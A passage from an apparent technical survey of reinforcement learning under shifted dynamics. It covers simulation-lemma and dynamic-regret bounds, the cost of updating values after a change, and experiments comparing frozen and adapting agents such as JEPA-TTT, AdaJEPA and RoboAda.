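False alarms also become more likely when a system runs many detectors at once. *DARLING* (2026) monitors rewards and transitions separately for many states and actions, and its proof bounds the overall chance of a false alarm by adding up the chances for the individual detectors. With 1,000 detectors that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. To lower the bound, each detector needs a higher threshold and so takes longer to respond.

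The agent has to respond when the detector raises an alarm. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) deals with a simpler setting, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. After an alarm, the paper's algorithm discards the estimate for the affected option, resets the detector and collects a fixed number of new observations. A deep reinforcement-learning system could similarly empty its replay buffer, raise its step size or reset part of its network. It could also switch to a policy stored from earlier conditions, if it has one.

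A false alarm does more harm with some of these responses than with others. Switching policies is easy to undo, but resetting a network destroys weights that may have been working well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, 2024) developed detectors that monitor an agent's states and actions, its behavior or its uncertainty. In the experiments, rewards depended on how much recent experience the detector compared, and leveled off once this window was large enough. Several of the changes were in lighting, not dynamics. A detector that monitors observations will respond to both, so operators cannot tell from an alarm alone what has changed.

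### What each method needs

The strategies require different things from operators after the dynamics change. In the table, "on the device" means computing that must happen while the agent is in use.

| Method | Measured reward after the shift | Simulator | Stored data | Computing on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization or worst-case training | No | Before deployment | None | Policy only |
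| History-conditioned policy | No | Before deployment | The last half second to several minutes | Policy and memory |
| Off-policy fine-tuning | Yes | Not required | New attempts, usually mixed with old data | Policy only |
| On-policy fine-tuning on the machine | Yes | Not required | Latest batch only | Policy only, if training runs elsewhere |
| System identification and retraining | No | After the shift | Recorded motion from the changed machine | Policy only |
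| Retraining inside a world model | No, if the model can predict the reward | For pretraining, in the method of Dai and colleagues | Recorded motion from the changed machine | Policy only |
| Online value and policy updates | Yes, throughout use | Not required | Optional replay buffer | Policy and training |
| Online world-model updates | No, if the planner can score outcomes | Not required | Optional replay buffer | Planner and training |

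Several strategies need a reward signal. Without one, the operator of a household robot, for example, may have to rely on a frozen policy, recorded motion or a world model. Other strategies, including most of the frozen policies described here, need a good simulator. Fine-tuning and online learning are more practical for a recommendation service, which can't simulate its users accurately but gets a steady reward from their clicks.

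## What theory says about the loss from each strategy

Theorists calculate how far a frozen policy's return can fall when the dynamics change by a given amount. They separately calculate how much reward a learner must give up to keep pace with continually changing dynamics. The proofs about learners mostly cover tabular or linear problems, which limits what we can conclude from them about deep networks.

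### The worst case for a frozen policy

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. It bounds how much a policy's value, its expected return from a given state, can change when the dynamics change.

The lemma measures the shift by total variation distance, the share of probability that must be moved to turn the old distribution of next states into the new one. If a robot used to slip on 1% of its steps and now slips on 2%, the distance is 0.01.

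Suppose this distance is at most e for every state and action, and every reward lies between 0 and R. A policy's value then lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), the sum of R + γR + γ²R + … Let D be the largest change in the policy's value in any state. Two effects contribute to it:

- The shift moves at most a share e of the probability to other next states, whose values differ by at most R/(1 − γ).
- The value of the next state may itself have changed by up to D.

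Both effects come one step later, so they are discounted by γ:

D ≤ γ ( eR/(1 − γ) + D ).

Solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ γeR / (1 − γ)².

With e = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, and 99 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99. The agent looks ten times further ahead in the second case, which multiplies the highest possible value by 10 and the bound by 110.

Operators usually care more about the gap between the frozen policy and the best policy for the new dynamics. Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that a policy that was optimal before the shift ends up at most 2D below the new optimum. Before the shift, the new best policy was worth no more than the old one. The shift can raise the new best policy's value by at most D and lower the old one's by at most D. If the frozen policy was already c below the old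 optimum, as a cautious policy from domain randomization typically would be, the limit becomes 2D + c.

The lemma also covers history-conditioned policies, if we count the contents of the memory as part of the state.

### Why the actual loss is usually smaller

The formula overstates even the worst case. It lets the shift misplace a further share e of the probability at every step, so with e = 0.01 the misplaced total passes 100% after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the old and new distributions of states still overlap, which is at least (1 − e)^t after t steps. This gives an exact worst case:

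R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

For e = 0.01, the limit is 0.83 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. The following example reaches it. A robot earns one point per step while it is upright and never falls under the old dynamics. Under the new dynamics, it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can never get up again.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as evidence that the standard bound is tight, and argues that progress must therefore come from training simulators differently. The bound is tight for very small e, where it agrees with the exact formula. At γ = 0.99, however, a shift of only 1% makes the standard bound about twice the exact value.

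Most shifts do less damage than a permanent fall. If each extra slip reduces the robot's future reward by 5 points instead of all 100, the same derivation gives a bound of γ × e × 5/(1 − γ), or about 5 out of 100. A policy that can recover from small disturbances therefore loses far less than the lemma's bound.

Where the dynamics change also matters. The lemma uses the largest change in any state, even one the robot never enters. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average change over the states and actions the policy visits. If an icy patch changes the probabilities by 0.5 but the robot spends only one step in a thousand there, the average is 0.0005.

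Total variation is also a poor measure for most robots, because it ignores how close two outcomes are. Suppose a new load changes the next joint angle by a thousandth of a degree in a deterministic simulator. The old and new outcomes never coincide, so e = 1 and the bound is useless, although the robot may walk just as well as before. Lobel and Parr mention related work on smooth dynamics that avoids this problem by measuring the distance between outcomes.

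### How much a learner should remember

A learner's loss depends on how much the dynamics change in total, which theorists measure by a variation budget. For a task with episodes of H steps, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, define it for the dynamics as

B = Σ_m Σ_h max_{s,a} ‖ P_h^{m+1}(· | s, a) − P_h^m(· | s, a) ‖₁,

where m numbers the episodes and h the steps within an episode. They add a similar term for rewards, which is zero under a pure dynamics shift. The norm ‖·‖₁ is twice the total variation distance, so a shift of 0.01 at every step of a 100-step episode uses up 2 units of the budget. A return to the old dynamics uses another 2.

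A frozen policy's loss depends instead on the distance between the current dynamics and those it trained on. If a floor keeps alternating between slightly wet and dry, the variation budget grows without limit, but the dynamics stay close to those the policy trained on. The frozen policy can then do better than a learner that keeps adapting to the changes.

The learner's loss is its dynamic regret,

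Σ_m ( V*_m − V_m ),

where V*_m is the value of the best policy for episode m and V_m is the value of the policy that the learner used. Ordinary regret is less demanding, because it compares the learner with the single policy that is best over all episodes together.

*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) uses a simpler setting to analyze the trade-off that determines the best memory length. The learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward that depends linearly on the action's features. The coefficients drift, and the learner estimates them from its last W observations.

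- Random noise leaves an estimation error of about 1/√W, which shrinks as the memory grows.
- If the coefficients drift by b per step, the oldest observation is out of date by about bW, which grows with the memory.

Ignoring constants, the loss per step is therefore

L(W) = 1/√W + bW.

The loss is smallest at W = (2b)^(−2/3), where it equals about 1.9 × b^(1/3). This unavoidable loss grows with the cube root of the drift rate. If the drift is eight times as fast, this loss doubles and the best memory length falls to a quarter.

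| Memory length W | Loss per step, b = 0.0005 | Loss per step, b = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.21 | **0.30** |
| 100 | **0.15** | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 1.65 |

The bold figures are the lowest possible losses. A memory four times too long leads to a larger loss under the faster drift than under the slower drift, because outdated data then account for most of the error.

In the same rough model, a frozen policy that starts out optimal loses about bn per step after n steps of steady drift in one direction. For the first 600 steps at b = 0.0005, its total loss stays below that of the learner with the best memory.

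A fine-tuned policy starts with the learner's two errors, and its loss then grows as the dynamics drift until the next round. If operators fine-tune every K steps, this growth adds an average of bK/2 per step. With b = 0.0005, an interval of 1,000 steps adds 0.25, which is more than the online learner's entire loss of 0.15. Suppose each round also has a fixed cost F, as in the earlier break-even example. The extra cost per step is then F/K + bK/2, which is lowest at K = √(2F/b). If drift becomes four times as fast, the best interval is half as long.

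### The loss that no learner can avoid

Over T steps, the drift rate is b = B/T, so a loss of b^(1/3) per step adds up to B^(1/3) T^(2/3). Cheung and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in their setting, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Mao and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for reinforcement learning. For any algorithm, there is a changing environment in which its dynamic regret is at least on the order of

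S^(1/3) A^(1/3) B^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

The proof divides the T steps into segments of N steps, each with a new problem in which two actions differ in reward by 1/√N. The learner needs about N observations to tell which action is better, so it loses about √N in every segment, or T/√N in total. Shorter segments would increase the total loss, but they also use more of the variation budget, because each of the T/N changes is about 1/√N. To stay within the budget, N must therefore be at least (T/B)^(2/3), and at that value the total loss is B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

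The most harmful changes in this proof are small and frequent, so the learner has barely identified one before the next arrives. A single large shift with the same budget can be much easier to handle, especially if a change detector flags it quickly.

The lower bound applies to tasks with episodes of fixed length, finitely many states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. In the hard environments, only the dynamics change, and nothing the agent learned before a change helps it afterwards. Mao and colleagues also give an algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, that comes close to the bound. It erases its estimates on a fixed schedule and favors actions it has tried too rarely to rule out. Its guaranteed regret exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H^(1/3), or about 4.6 for episodes of 100 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In a small simulated task with abrupt changes, it earned 1.36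 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend the cube-root law to problems with an unlimited number of states, provided that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. They also point out that the law implies that if the total variation keeps growing in proportion to time, no algorithm can bring its average loss per step to zero, however long it learns.

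All these schedules depend on the drift rate, which operators seldom know. Cheung and colleagues avoid needing it by dividing time into blocks and trying different memory lengths, with a second learning algorithm choosing among them by the reward each one yields. The guaranteed loss per step then grows with b^(1/4) instead of b^(1/3). At b = 0.0001 these factors are 0.10 and 0.046, so not knowing the drift rate roughly doubles the guaranteed loss. Mao and colleagues report that a later method by Wei and Luo avoids most of this increase, but it must run many copies of the learner and switch among them.

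### The computing cost of one small change

Regret measures lost reward but not computation. Even if an engineer has completely solved a problem and knows exactly which transition probability has changed, that single change can make most of the old solution wrong. For example, if the only bridge in a city closes, the best direction may change at nearly every junction, and rewriting the full table of directions takes about as long as making the first one.

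A deep network stores no such table, so Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, set an easier task in which the algorithm only has to keep an approximate value for the starting state. An adversary changes two transition probabilities of one state and action at a time. They proved that the computing time per change, averaged over a long sequence, must in the worst case be nearly proportional to S × A × H, which is about as much as starting over.

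Their proof reduces a problem about sets to one of updating values. Given two lists of n sets each, the set problem is to decide whether some set in the second list lies inside a set in the first, or whether all the overlaps are tiny. In the environment, the agent picks a set from the first list and lands on a random element of it, which pays a reward if it belongs to the current set from the second list. The value of the starting state therefore measures how well the best choice overlaps with the current set. The adversary goes through the second list one set at a time, making only a few changes for each. If an algorithm could update the value quickly after each change, it would solve the set problem in much less than n² steps.

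To rule that out, Papadimitriou and Peng assumed the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula whose clauses each have at most k variables can be true. According to SETH, no algorithm remains substantially faster than trying all 2^n combinations of n true-or-false values as k grows.

The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT in 2^{o(n)} time for every fixed k, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate result for k = 3. Either result refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which SETH implies, and therefore refutes SETH too. Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs.

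The theorem of Papadimitriou and Peng therefore no longer shows that small updates require a lot of computation, though they still might. The link between the set problem and the update problem is still valid, but refuting SETH does not by itself provide a fast algorithm for either. The refutation also does not speed up practical work. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every combination only for formulas with more than 10^10000 variables.

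In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted two other standard hardness assumptions, the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses. The update theorem did not use them, but their history is a reason for caution about such assumptions. The main evidence for them was that many people had failed to find faster algorithms, according to a note written two years earlier and reprinted in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

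Papadimitriou and Peng's positive result, which does not depend on SETH, covers the case where the only change is the addition of a new action. Their algorithm keeps the value accurate to within ε in an average time on the order of H⁵/ε³ per addition, ignoring logarithmic factors. With H = 10 and ε = 1, that is on the order of 100,000 operations, regardless of the number of states. A new action can only raise a state's value, so the algorithm passes a change on to other states only when the rise is large enough to matter, and each value can rise only a limited number of times. The result applies to a robot that gains a new tool but not to one with a worn joint, because wear changes the results of existing actions and can lower their values.

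### When the best agents never stop learning

Abel and colleagues call an agent a continual learner if it never settles on one member of its basis. They classify a problem as continual reinforcement learning if all of the best agents that a designer could build for it are continual learners.

They illustrate this with ten small grid worlds that differ in their walls and rewards. The active world has a 0.1% chance of changing at each step, and the agent cannot see directly which one it is in. No single rule for choosing actions based on position is best in all ten. Over 250 runs, a learner with a constant step size of 0.1 earned a higher average reward than one whose step size shrank to zero.

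As with the A1, the answer depends on the basis, which here consists of rules that ignore the past. If a designer adds a policy that uses the history to recognize each world, and that policy is among the best agents, the problem no longer meets the definition. Abel and colleagues prove that nearly every problem that meets the definition would fail to meet it under some other basis. They argue that limits on memory and computing narrow the choice of basis in practice.

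An operator can't use the definition as a test for deployment either. It concerns only the best available agents in the long run, and does not show how much an ordinary learner would gain or how much damage it would do while learning. Abel and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given agent will ever settle.

### Why tracking can help in a fixed world

A tracking agent keeps adjusting to recent experience instead of converging to one final solution. This is useful when the dynamics change, but Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) argue in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that tracking can also be better than converging when the dynamics stay the same.

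Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two halls and spends 100 steps in each. It has to predict a signal that is always 1 in the first hall and 0 in the second, but it can store only one number and cannot see which hall it is in. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 at every step. A tracking learner with a step size of 0.1 starts each visit with an error of almost 1, which shrinks by 10% per step, so its average squared error is about 0.05.

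The rules of this world never change, but the learner's memory is too small to represent both halls at once, so it does better by learning the current hall and overwriting the other. This helps only if the robot also stays in each hall for a long time. If the robot changes halls every 10 steps, the same learner's average error is about 0.25, no better than the fixed prediction's.

In her thesis, *Investigating Experience*, Koop (2008) calls the necessary property temporal coherence, the tendency of experience to stay similar over short periods. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the advantage first in a small artificial task and then in Go, whose rules are fixed but which has far too many positions for a learner to represent each one exactly. An agent that adapts to the positions arising in the current game can play them better than one that must use the same compromise for every game. Koop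 also tested an algorithm that tunes its own step size. It found the best setting with and without temporal coherence, but the tuning made a large difference only when experience was coherent.

The argument is weaker for large networks with good inputs. If the robot's inputs showed which hall it was in, a fixed policy could store the predictions for both halls and would lose nothing when the robot moved between them.

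### What the results leave open about deep networks

The simulation lemma applies to any fixed policy, including a deep network, because its derivation doesn't depend on how the policy is represented. The results about learners depend much more on the learner using a table or a linear function.

One reason is the number of states. The A1 robot has 26 continuous readings of angles, speeds and tilt. Dividing each into only ten levels gives 10²⁶ states. With rewards between 0 and 1, no learner can lose more than T over T steps, so a guarantee above T adds no information. Even with every other factor set to 1, the guarantee for RestartQ-UCB falls below T only after 10²⁶ steps, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ years at 100 steps a second. The guarantees for linear problems don't depend on the number of states, but they require someone to supply suitable features in advance, whereas a deep network has to learn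 its features.

The theoretical guarantees may be too optimistic for a deep network that keeps learning throughout its use, for two reasons. First, they assume that values are stored in a table, where changing one entry leaves the others intact, so an algorithm forgets only what it is designed to erase. In a deep network, states share weights, so an update for one state can also change its outputs for others. Second, the guarantees assume that a restarted learner learns as well the hundredth time as the first, but deep networks can lose plasticity, meaning they become less able to learn after long training.

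These regret bounds also measure mistakes only by the reward lost. RestartQ-UCB explores by trying actions that might be good, and its analysis assumes that each episode starts afresh regardless of what happened in the last one. A physical robot that explores this way may break and be unable to start the next episode.

The lower bounds may overstate the loss. In the hard environments that Mao and colleagues use, each change makes all earlier knowledge useless. When a robot picks up a load, its legs and the laws of physics stay the same, so a pretrained network may need only a small correction. How much the network can reuse depends on its training and the particular shift, which the formulas don't include.

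## Simulation experiments with a single change

The simplest experiments to test how much a pretrained network can reuse after a shift change the dynamics once, in a simulator, and compare a frozen agent with one that learns. Simulators are useful here because experimenters know when the change happens and can copy a trained agent exactly and repeat the change with different random seeds.

### What the design isolates

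An agent that improves after a change may have improved only because it kept practicing. Dong, Saint-Germain and daCunha (2026), in *When Experience Helps or Hinders*, had language models revise the movement rules of simulated robots while each robot's controller kept learning. In one test, a briefly trained controller improved after it received new rules, but an identical copy that kept practicing under the old rules improved more, so the first controller's improvement was not evidence that the new rules helped.

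Hirschowitz and Ramos (2026), in *Warp*, trained a policy for each of four simulated robot-arm tasks, froze it and made one change per task. They multiplied the mass of a cube by 500, of a T-shaped block by 5 and of a peg by 2, and in the fourth task they halved the clearance around a peg. Small add-on networks then learned from rewards to modify the frozen policy's actions. All add-ons for a task started from the same policy and trained for 2 million steps. They chose each add-on's best checkpoint with one set of random seeds and measured its score with another, because a checkpoint that scores best partly by luck usually does worse on a second test.

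They report the share of the lost return that each add-on regained:

(J_adapted − J_shifted) / (J_original − J_shifted).

If a shift cuts the return from 90 to 30 and adaptation raises it to 75, the share of the lost return regained is 45/60, or 0.75. An add-on that could widen or narrow the range of actions regained 0.88 of the loss, while one that could only add an offset regained 0.21. Both were trained with evolution strategies, which try many random variations of the weights and move toward the better ones. With PPO, the ranking varied from task to task, so the result depends on the training method as well as the add-on.

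Experimenters also choose the size of the shift. The cube-pushing policy coped fairly well with smaller increases in mass, so Hirschowitz and Ramos increased the mass by a factor of 500 to produce a clear drop in performance. Such tests measure how well a method restores performance, but not how often a frozen policy would need that correction.

### JEPA-TTT: online learning over 500 episodes

Zhang and colleagues used the single-change design to test JEPA-TTT, their method for updating a world model without rewards. For each of four tasks, they recorded 3,000 episodes under the original dynamics and trained a world model. Its encoder compresses each camera image into 192 numbers, and its predictor estimates what those numbers will be after the next five actions. They then trained a reward model to score the encoded images.

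After the shift, the agent repeats four steps:

1. **Plan and act.** The agent plans with the current predictor and carries out five actions.
2. **Store.** The program saves overlapping windows of experience, each with four images taken five steps apart and the actions between them. A new window starts at every step instead of every fifth, which yields about five times as many.
3. **Update.** For every 64 new windows, the program draws 64 at random from all those stored since the shift. It takes one gradient step to bring the predictor's output closer to the encoded images that actually followed.
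4. **Carry over.** The next episode begins with the updated predictor, the state of the optimizer and all the stored windows.

The store is empty when the shift occurs, so the predictor never trains on outdated examples. This advantage comes partly from the experiment's design, because in normal use the program would have to detect the shift before it could identify which examples to discard.

The amount of learning is modest. In three of the tasks, an episode lasts 50 steps, so the agent gets 25,000 steps of experience. Each window spans 20 steps, so an episode contains about 31 windows and the whole run allows roughly 240 updates. The fourth task, PushT, has 300-step episodes and allows about 2,200 updates.

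#### The eight shifts

Each task has two shifts, and the score runs from 0 to 1.

- **PushT.** A round pusher moves a T-shaped block onto a target. In one shift, the pusher moves at 90 degrees to the commanded direction. In the other, the pusher obeys, but the block moves at 90 degrees to its normal response.
- **Two-Room.** An agent has to pass through a doorway. Its movements turn away from the command by up to 75 degrees, depending either on its horizontal position alone ("wave") or on both coordinates ("grid").
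- **Reacher.** An arm with two joints has to reach a set posture. The shift mixes the two motor commands, by a rotation of up to 155 degrees in one version and 165 in the other, depending on the joint angles.
- **Cube.** A robot arm moves its gripper to a point above a cube. In the "crosstalk" shift, the commands for any two directions also affect the third. In the "delay" shift, commands arrive one step late and act along the wrong axes.

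These changes are more severe and more unusual than a heavier load or a worn joint. Most of them scramble the agent's commands, so a plan that was right before the change can move the agent in the wrong direction.

#### The results

The frozen baseline uses the same world model, reward model and planner but never updates them. A second baseline is an adapted version of AdaJEPA, which discards its updates after each episode. The third is a separately pretrained PPO policy that keeps learning from the true rewards and is updated every ten episodes.

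| Shift | Original dynamics, frozen | New dynamics, frozen | PPO, best | AdaJEPA | JEPA-TTT, average | JEPA-TTT, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, pusher | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| PushT, block | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two-Room, wave | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Two-Room, grid | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Reacher, 155° | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
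| Reacher, 165° | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Cube, crosstalk | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Cube, delay | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| **Mean** | **0.68** | **0.27** | **0.31** | **0.30** | **0.57** | **0.68** |

JEPA-TTT raised the mean best score from 0.267 to 0.678. The mean "average" score, which is based on the area under the performance curve, rose to 0.571. JEPA-TTT did better than all three baselines on every shift.

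The mean best score is almost the same as the frozen model's score before the shift, but not every task fully recovered. By Hirschowitz and Ramos's measure, JEPA-TTT at its best regained nearly all of the loss in Two-Room and Cube, but only about 62% and 51% on the two Reacher shifts. In PushT it regained more than 100% because the original model was poor at the task, so part of that gain probably comes from further training that would have helped even without a shift.

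PPO's weak result is little evidence against fine-tuning with rewards in general, because 25,000 steps is very little data for PPO. PPO also started from a different agent, so the comparison is less controlled than the one with the frozen world model. Its three runs on the Two-Room wave shift varied so much that a single run could have led to very different conclusions. One agent never left the first room, one found the doorway after about 350 episodes, and one found it within 50.

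JEPA-TTT's own results varied much less between runs, but all three runs started from the same pretrained model. The spread therefore reflects differences in experience after the shift, and a different pretrained model might adapt better or worse.

### Why it helped to keep the updates

Zhang and colleagues compared two versions that differed only in whether they carried learning over between episodes. Both trained on windows from the current episode, in batches of eight, and made the same number of updates. One kept its predictor and optimizer state from episode to episode, while the other reset them. The version that kept them had a mean best score of 0.729 and an area under the curve of 0.637, compared with 0.289 and 0.273 for the version that reset them.

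In the 50-step tasks, the version that resets has little chance to learn, because its first batch is complete only after more than half of the episode, and the episode ends three or four updates later. Short episodes are only part of the explanation. A PushT episode allows about 35 updates, but with the rotated pusher the resetting version scored 0.105, against 0.468 for the version that does not reset. The predictor had to relearn the effect of every command, and 35 small updates were far too few for that.

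The version that kept its updates also scored higher than the main method (0.678), although it never reused windows from earlier episodes. On the two Reacher shifts it scored 0.94 and 0.92, while the main method scored 0.76 and 0.69. Its smaller batches allowed about eight times as many updates from the same amount of interaction, so the main method had probably made too few updates to finish adapting.

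Another comparison supports this explanation. The mean best score was 0.497 when the agent started a window every five steps and used each window once. Repeating the same windows to allow more updates raised it to 0.625. Starting a window at every step raised it to 0.671, and drawing at random from all stored windows added only 0.007. Recovery can therefore be slow because computing is limited, even when the agent has enough data.

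Planning did not improve in proportion to prediction accuracy. After 500 episodes, prediction error on a fixed set of test recordings had fallen by an average of 83%. The smallest reduction, 45%, was for the PushT shift that redirects the block, yet the score on that shift rose almost fivefold. On the Reacher shifts, the error fell by about 80%, but the arm remained well short of its original performance.

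### Updating when nothing has changed

An online learner also runs during the long periods when the dynamics stay the same. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by running JEPA-TTT for 500 episodes under the original dynamics.

| Task | Frozen | Updated, average | Updated, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.268 | 0.325 | 0.360 |
| Two-Room | 0.804 | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| Reacher | 0.9995 | 0.944 | 0.952 |
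| Cube | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.649 |
| **Mean** | **0.679** | **0.676** | **0.691** |

Updating the model did not consistently improve performance. It helped in PushT, where the original model had the most room to improve, and slightly hurt performance in Reacher, where the model was already almost perfect.

Updating made the agents slightly worse overall by average score but slightly better by best score. The best score is the highest of ten evaluations, so chance variation tends to raise it, while the frozen model has only one score. The same effect appears in the version that resets after every episode, which cannot improve from one evaluation to the next but still has a best score of 0.289 and an average of 0.273. This bias is far too small to explain JEPA-TTT's gains after a shift, but it could change the result of a close comparison.

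*RoboAda*, from a separate group (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), found more harm from updating. It applied seven existing adaptation methods to Cosmos Policy, a large pretrained robot policy, on simulated household tasks. Across all shifts, the frozen policy succeeded in 33.0% of episodes, AdaJEPA in 39.8% and JEPA-TTT in 45.5%. On an unchanged robot, all seven methods did more than five percentage points worse than the frozen policy. JEPA-TTT also brought no gain when the shift affected how the robot carried out its commands, the kind of change it had handled well in its original tests.

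These results come from developers of a competing method, who had to fit the older methods to a policy those methods were not designed for. The results still weaken the case for leaving updates on by default, because an operator may also need to add an adaptation method to an existing policy.

None of these tests covers a return to the old dynamics, so JEPA-TTT's 0.678 says nothing about forgetting.

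### Adapting within one episode

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) discards its accumulated learning and starts afresh, so a bad update can do no lasting damage. After each group of actions, it takes one gradient step on the five most recent transitions before the agent plans again. It changes only the last layers of the encoder and predictor, with a learning rate for the predictor ten times that of JEPA-TTT. Unlike JEPA-TTT, it needs an image of the goal, which the planner compares with predicted images.

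In their dynamics tests, Wang and colleagues tried two planners on a ball-in-a-maze task. One test reduced the ball's mass to a fifth of the original, and the other made damping 20 times as strong.

| Dynamics | Frozen, planner 1 | AdaJEPA, planner 1 | Frozen, planner 2 | AdaJEPA, planner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.7% | 83.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| Low mass | 77.3% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
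| High damping | 77.3% | 77.3% | 76.0% | 78.7% |

The gains are small compared with the variation between test sets (standard deviations of roughly 3 to 10 points). The frozen model also lost only two to eight points under the shifts, so there was little to regain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may infer the new dynamics from the last three images it receives, which would make it a simple history-conditioned predictor.

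The method helped more when the change was visible to the camera. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the success rate rose from 53.3% to 66.0% with one planner and from 49.3% to 55.3% with the other. When the agent had to push objects of unfamiliar shapes, the method nearly doubled the success rate. Each update added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds, while planning took between a quarter of a second and almost ten seconds.

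AdaJEPA's small gain in the JEPA-TTT comparison, from 0.267 to 0.297, is not surprising. Zhang and colleagues removed the goal image and tested AdaJEPA on shifts that need a large correction, but a few updates work better when the model is already nearly right.

A single episode also provides little variety in its data, because successive observations are similar and reveal only a narrow part of the new dynamics (*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, 2026). The paper's simple baseline, QMAX, stores recent observations, samples from them, and adjusts the policy toward actions that the pretrained value network rates highly. This recovered a significant part of the lost performance without rewards, even though the value network had learned its ratings before the shift.

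#### Correcting the commands instead of the network

RoboAda, the competing method, changes no network weights during use. After each group of actions, a pretrained model uses the robot's motion to estimate the command that the original robot would have needed to move that way. If the robot receives a command of 10 but moves as the original would have for 5, it is responding at half strength, so the next command should be twice as large.

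The program keeps three explanations for each direction of movement. The robot may be unchanged, it may scale and offset every command, or its response may depend on its current state, as when it has just picked up something heavy. The program gives more weight to explanations that predict new motion well. Because one explanation is that the robot is unchanged, the program makes little correction for random errors.

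In the test with Cosmos Policy, RoboAda succeeded in 69.6% of episodes and stayed within five points of the frozen policy on the unchanged robot. It identified how strongly the robot was responding within four to six groups of actions, far sooner than a world model can relearn its dynamics. RoboAda is this fast because it fits only a few numbers, so it needs a change that those numbers can describe. They describe a weaker motor well, but probably not a pusher that moves sideways when told to go forward, because RoboAda estimates each direction separately.

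### Two earlier approaches

Learning during use without rewards predates these world models. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) trained a policy whose image-processing layers also served a second task, predicting the action taken between two successive images. During use there is no reward, but the agent still has access to its own actions, so the second task can keep training the shared layers, with one update per step until the episode ends.

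They tested changed dynamics on a simulated arm that pushes an object. When they changed the object, the arm's mounting position and its speed together, success was 48% without updates and 76% with them. An ordinary frozen policy, trained without the second task, reached 56%, so updating gained 20 points over that policy, compared with 28 over the same policy without updates. When they changed only the mounting position, updating lowered success from 86% to 84%. Each figure comes from 50 configurations, so that two-point difference is a single trial.

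Hansen and colleagues also compared their method with fine-tuning on rewards from 1, 10 or 100 episodes in the new environment. That comparison used changed colors, not changed dynamics. The figures are average returns:

| Task | No updates | Without rewards | Fine-tuned, 1 episode | Fine-tuned, 10 episodes | Fine-tuned, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 406 | 468 | 395 | 489 | 561 |
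| Standing | 743 | 797 | 661 | 728 | 784 |
| Swinging up a pole | 585 | 630 | 538 | 605 | 650 |

Fine-tuning on one episode made the policy worse in all three tasks, probably because it fitted that episode too closely. Fine-tuning on 100 episodes overtook the reward-free method in two of the three. The standard deviations across ten seeds ranged from 29 to 104, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The fine-tuning used no data from the original environment, whereas Julian and colleagues mixed in such data when fine-tuning their grasping robot.

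Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer (2021), in *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided gradient updates after the shift altogether. They trained two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, so that every mixture

θ = zθ₁ + (1 − z)θ₂, with z between 0 and 1,

performed well under the original dynamics. A penalty kept the two sets from becoming alike. Policies along this line perform similarly before a shift but can react differently to unfamiliar conditions. After the shift, the agent tries several values of z for one episode each and keeps the one with the highest return.

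They tested this on 16 versions of HalfCheetah with changes of 25% or 50% in gravity, friction or the size and mass of body parts. A single policy averaged 7,697 points. The best of five policies on the line averaged 10,413, the best of ten 10,589 and the best of twenty 10,691, so most of the benefit came within five episodes. Much of the benefit came from having several policies to choose from, because the best of five separately trained policies averaged 9,410. Those five took five times as much training as a single policy, while the line took about as much as one.

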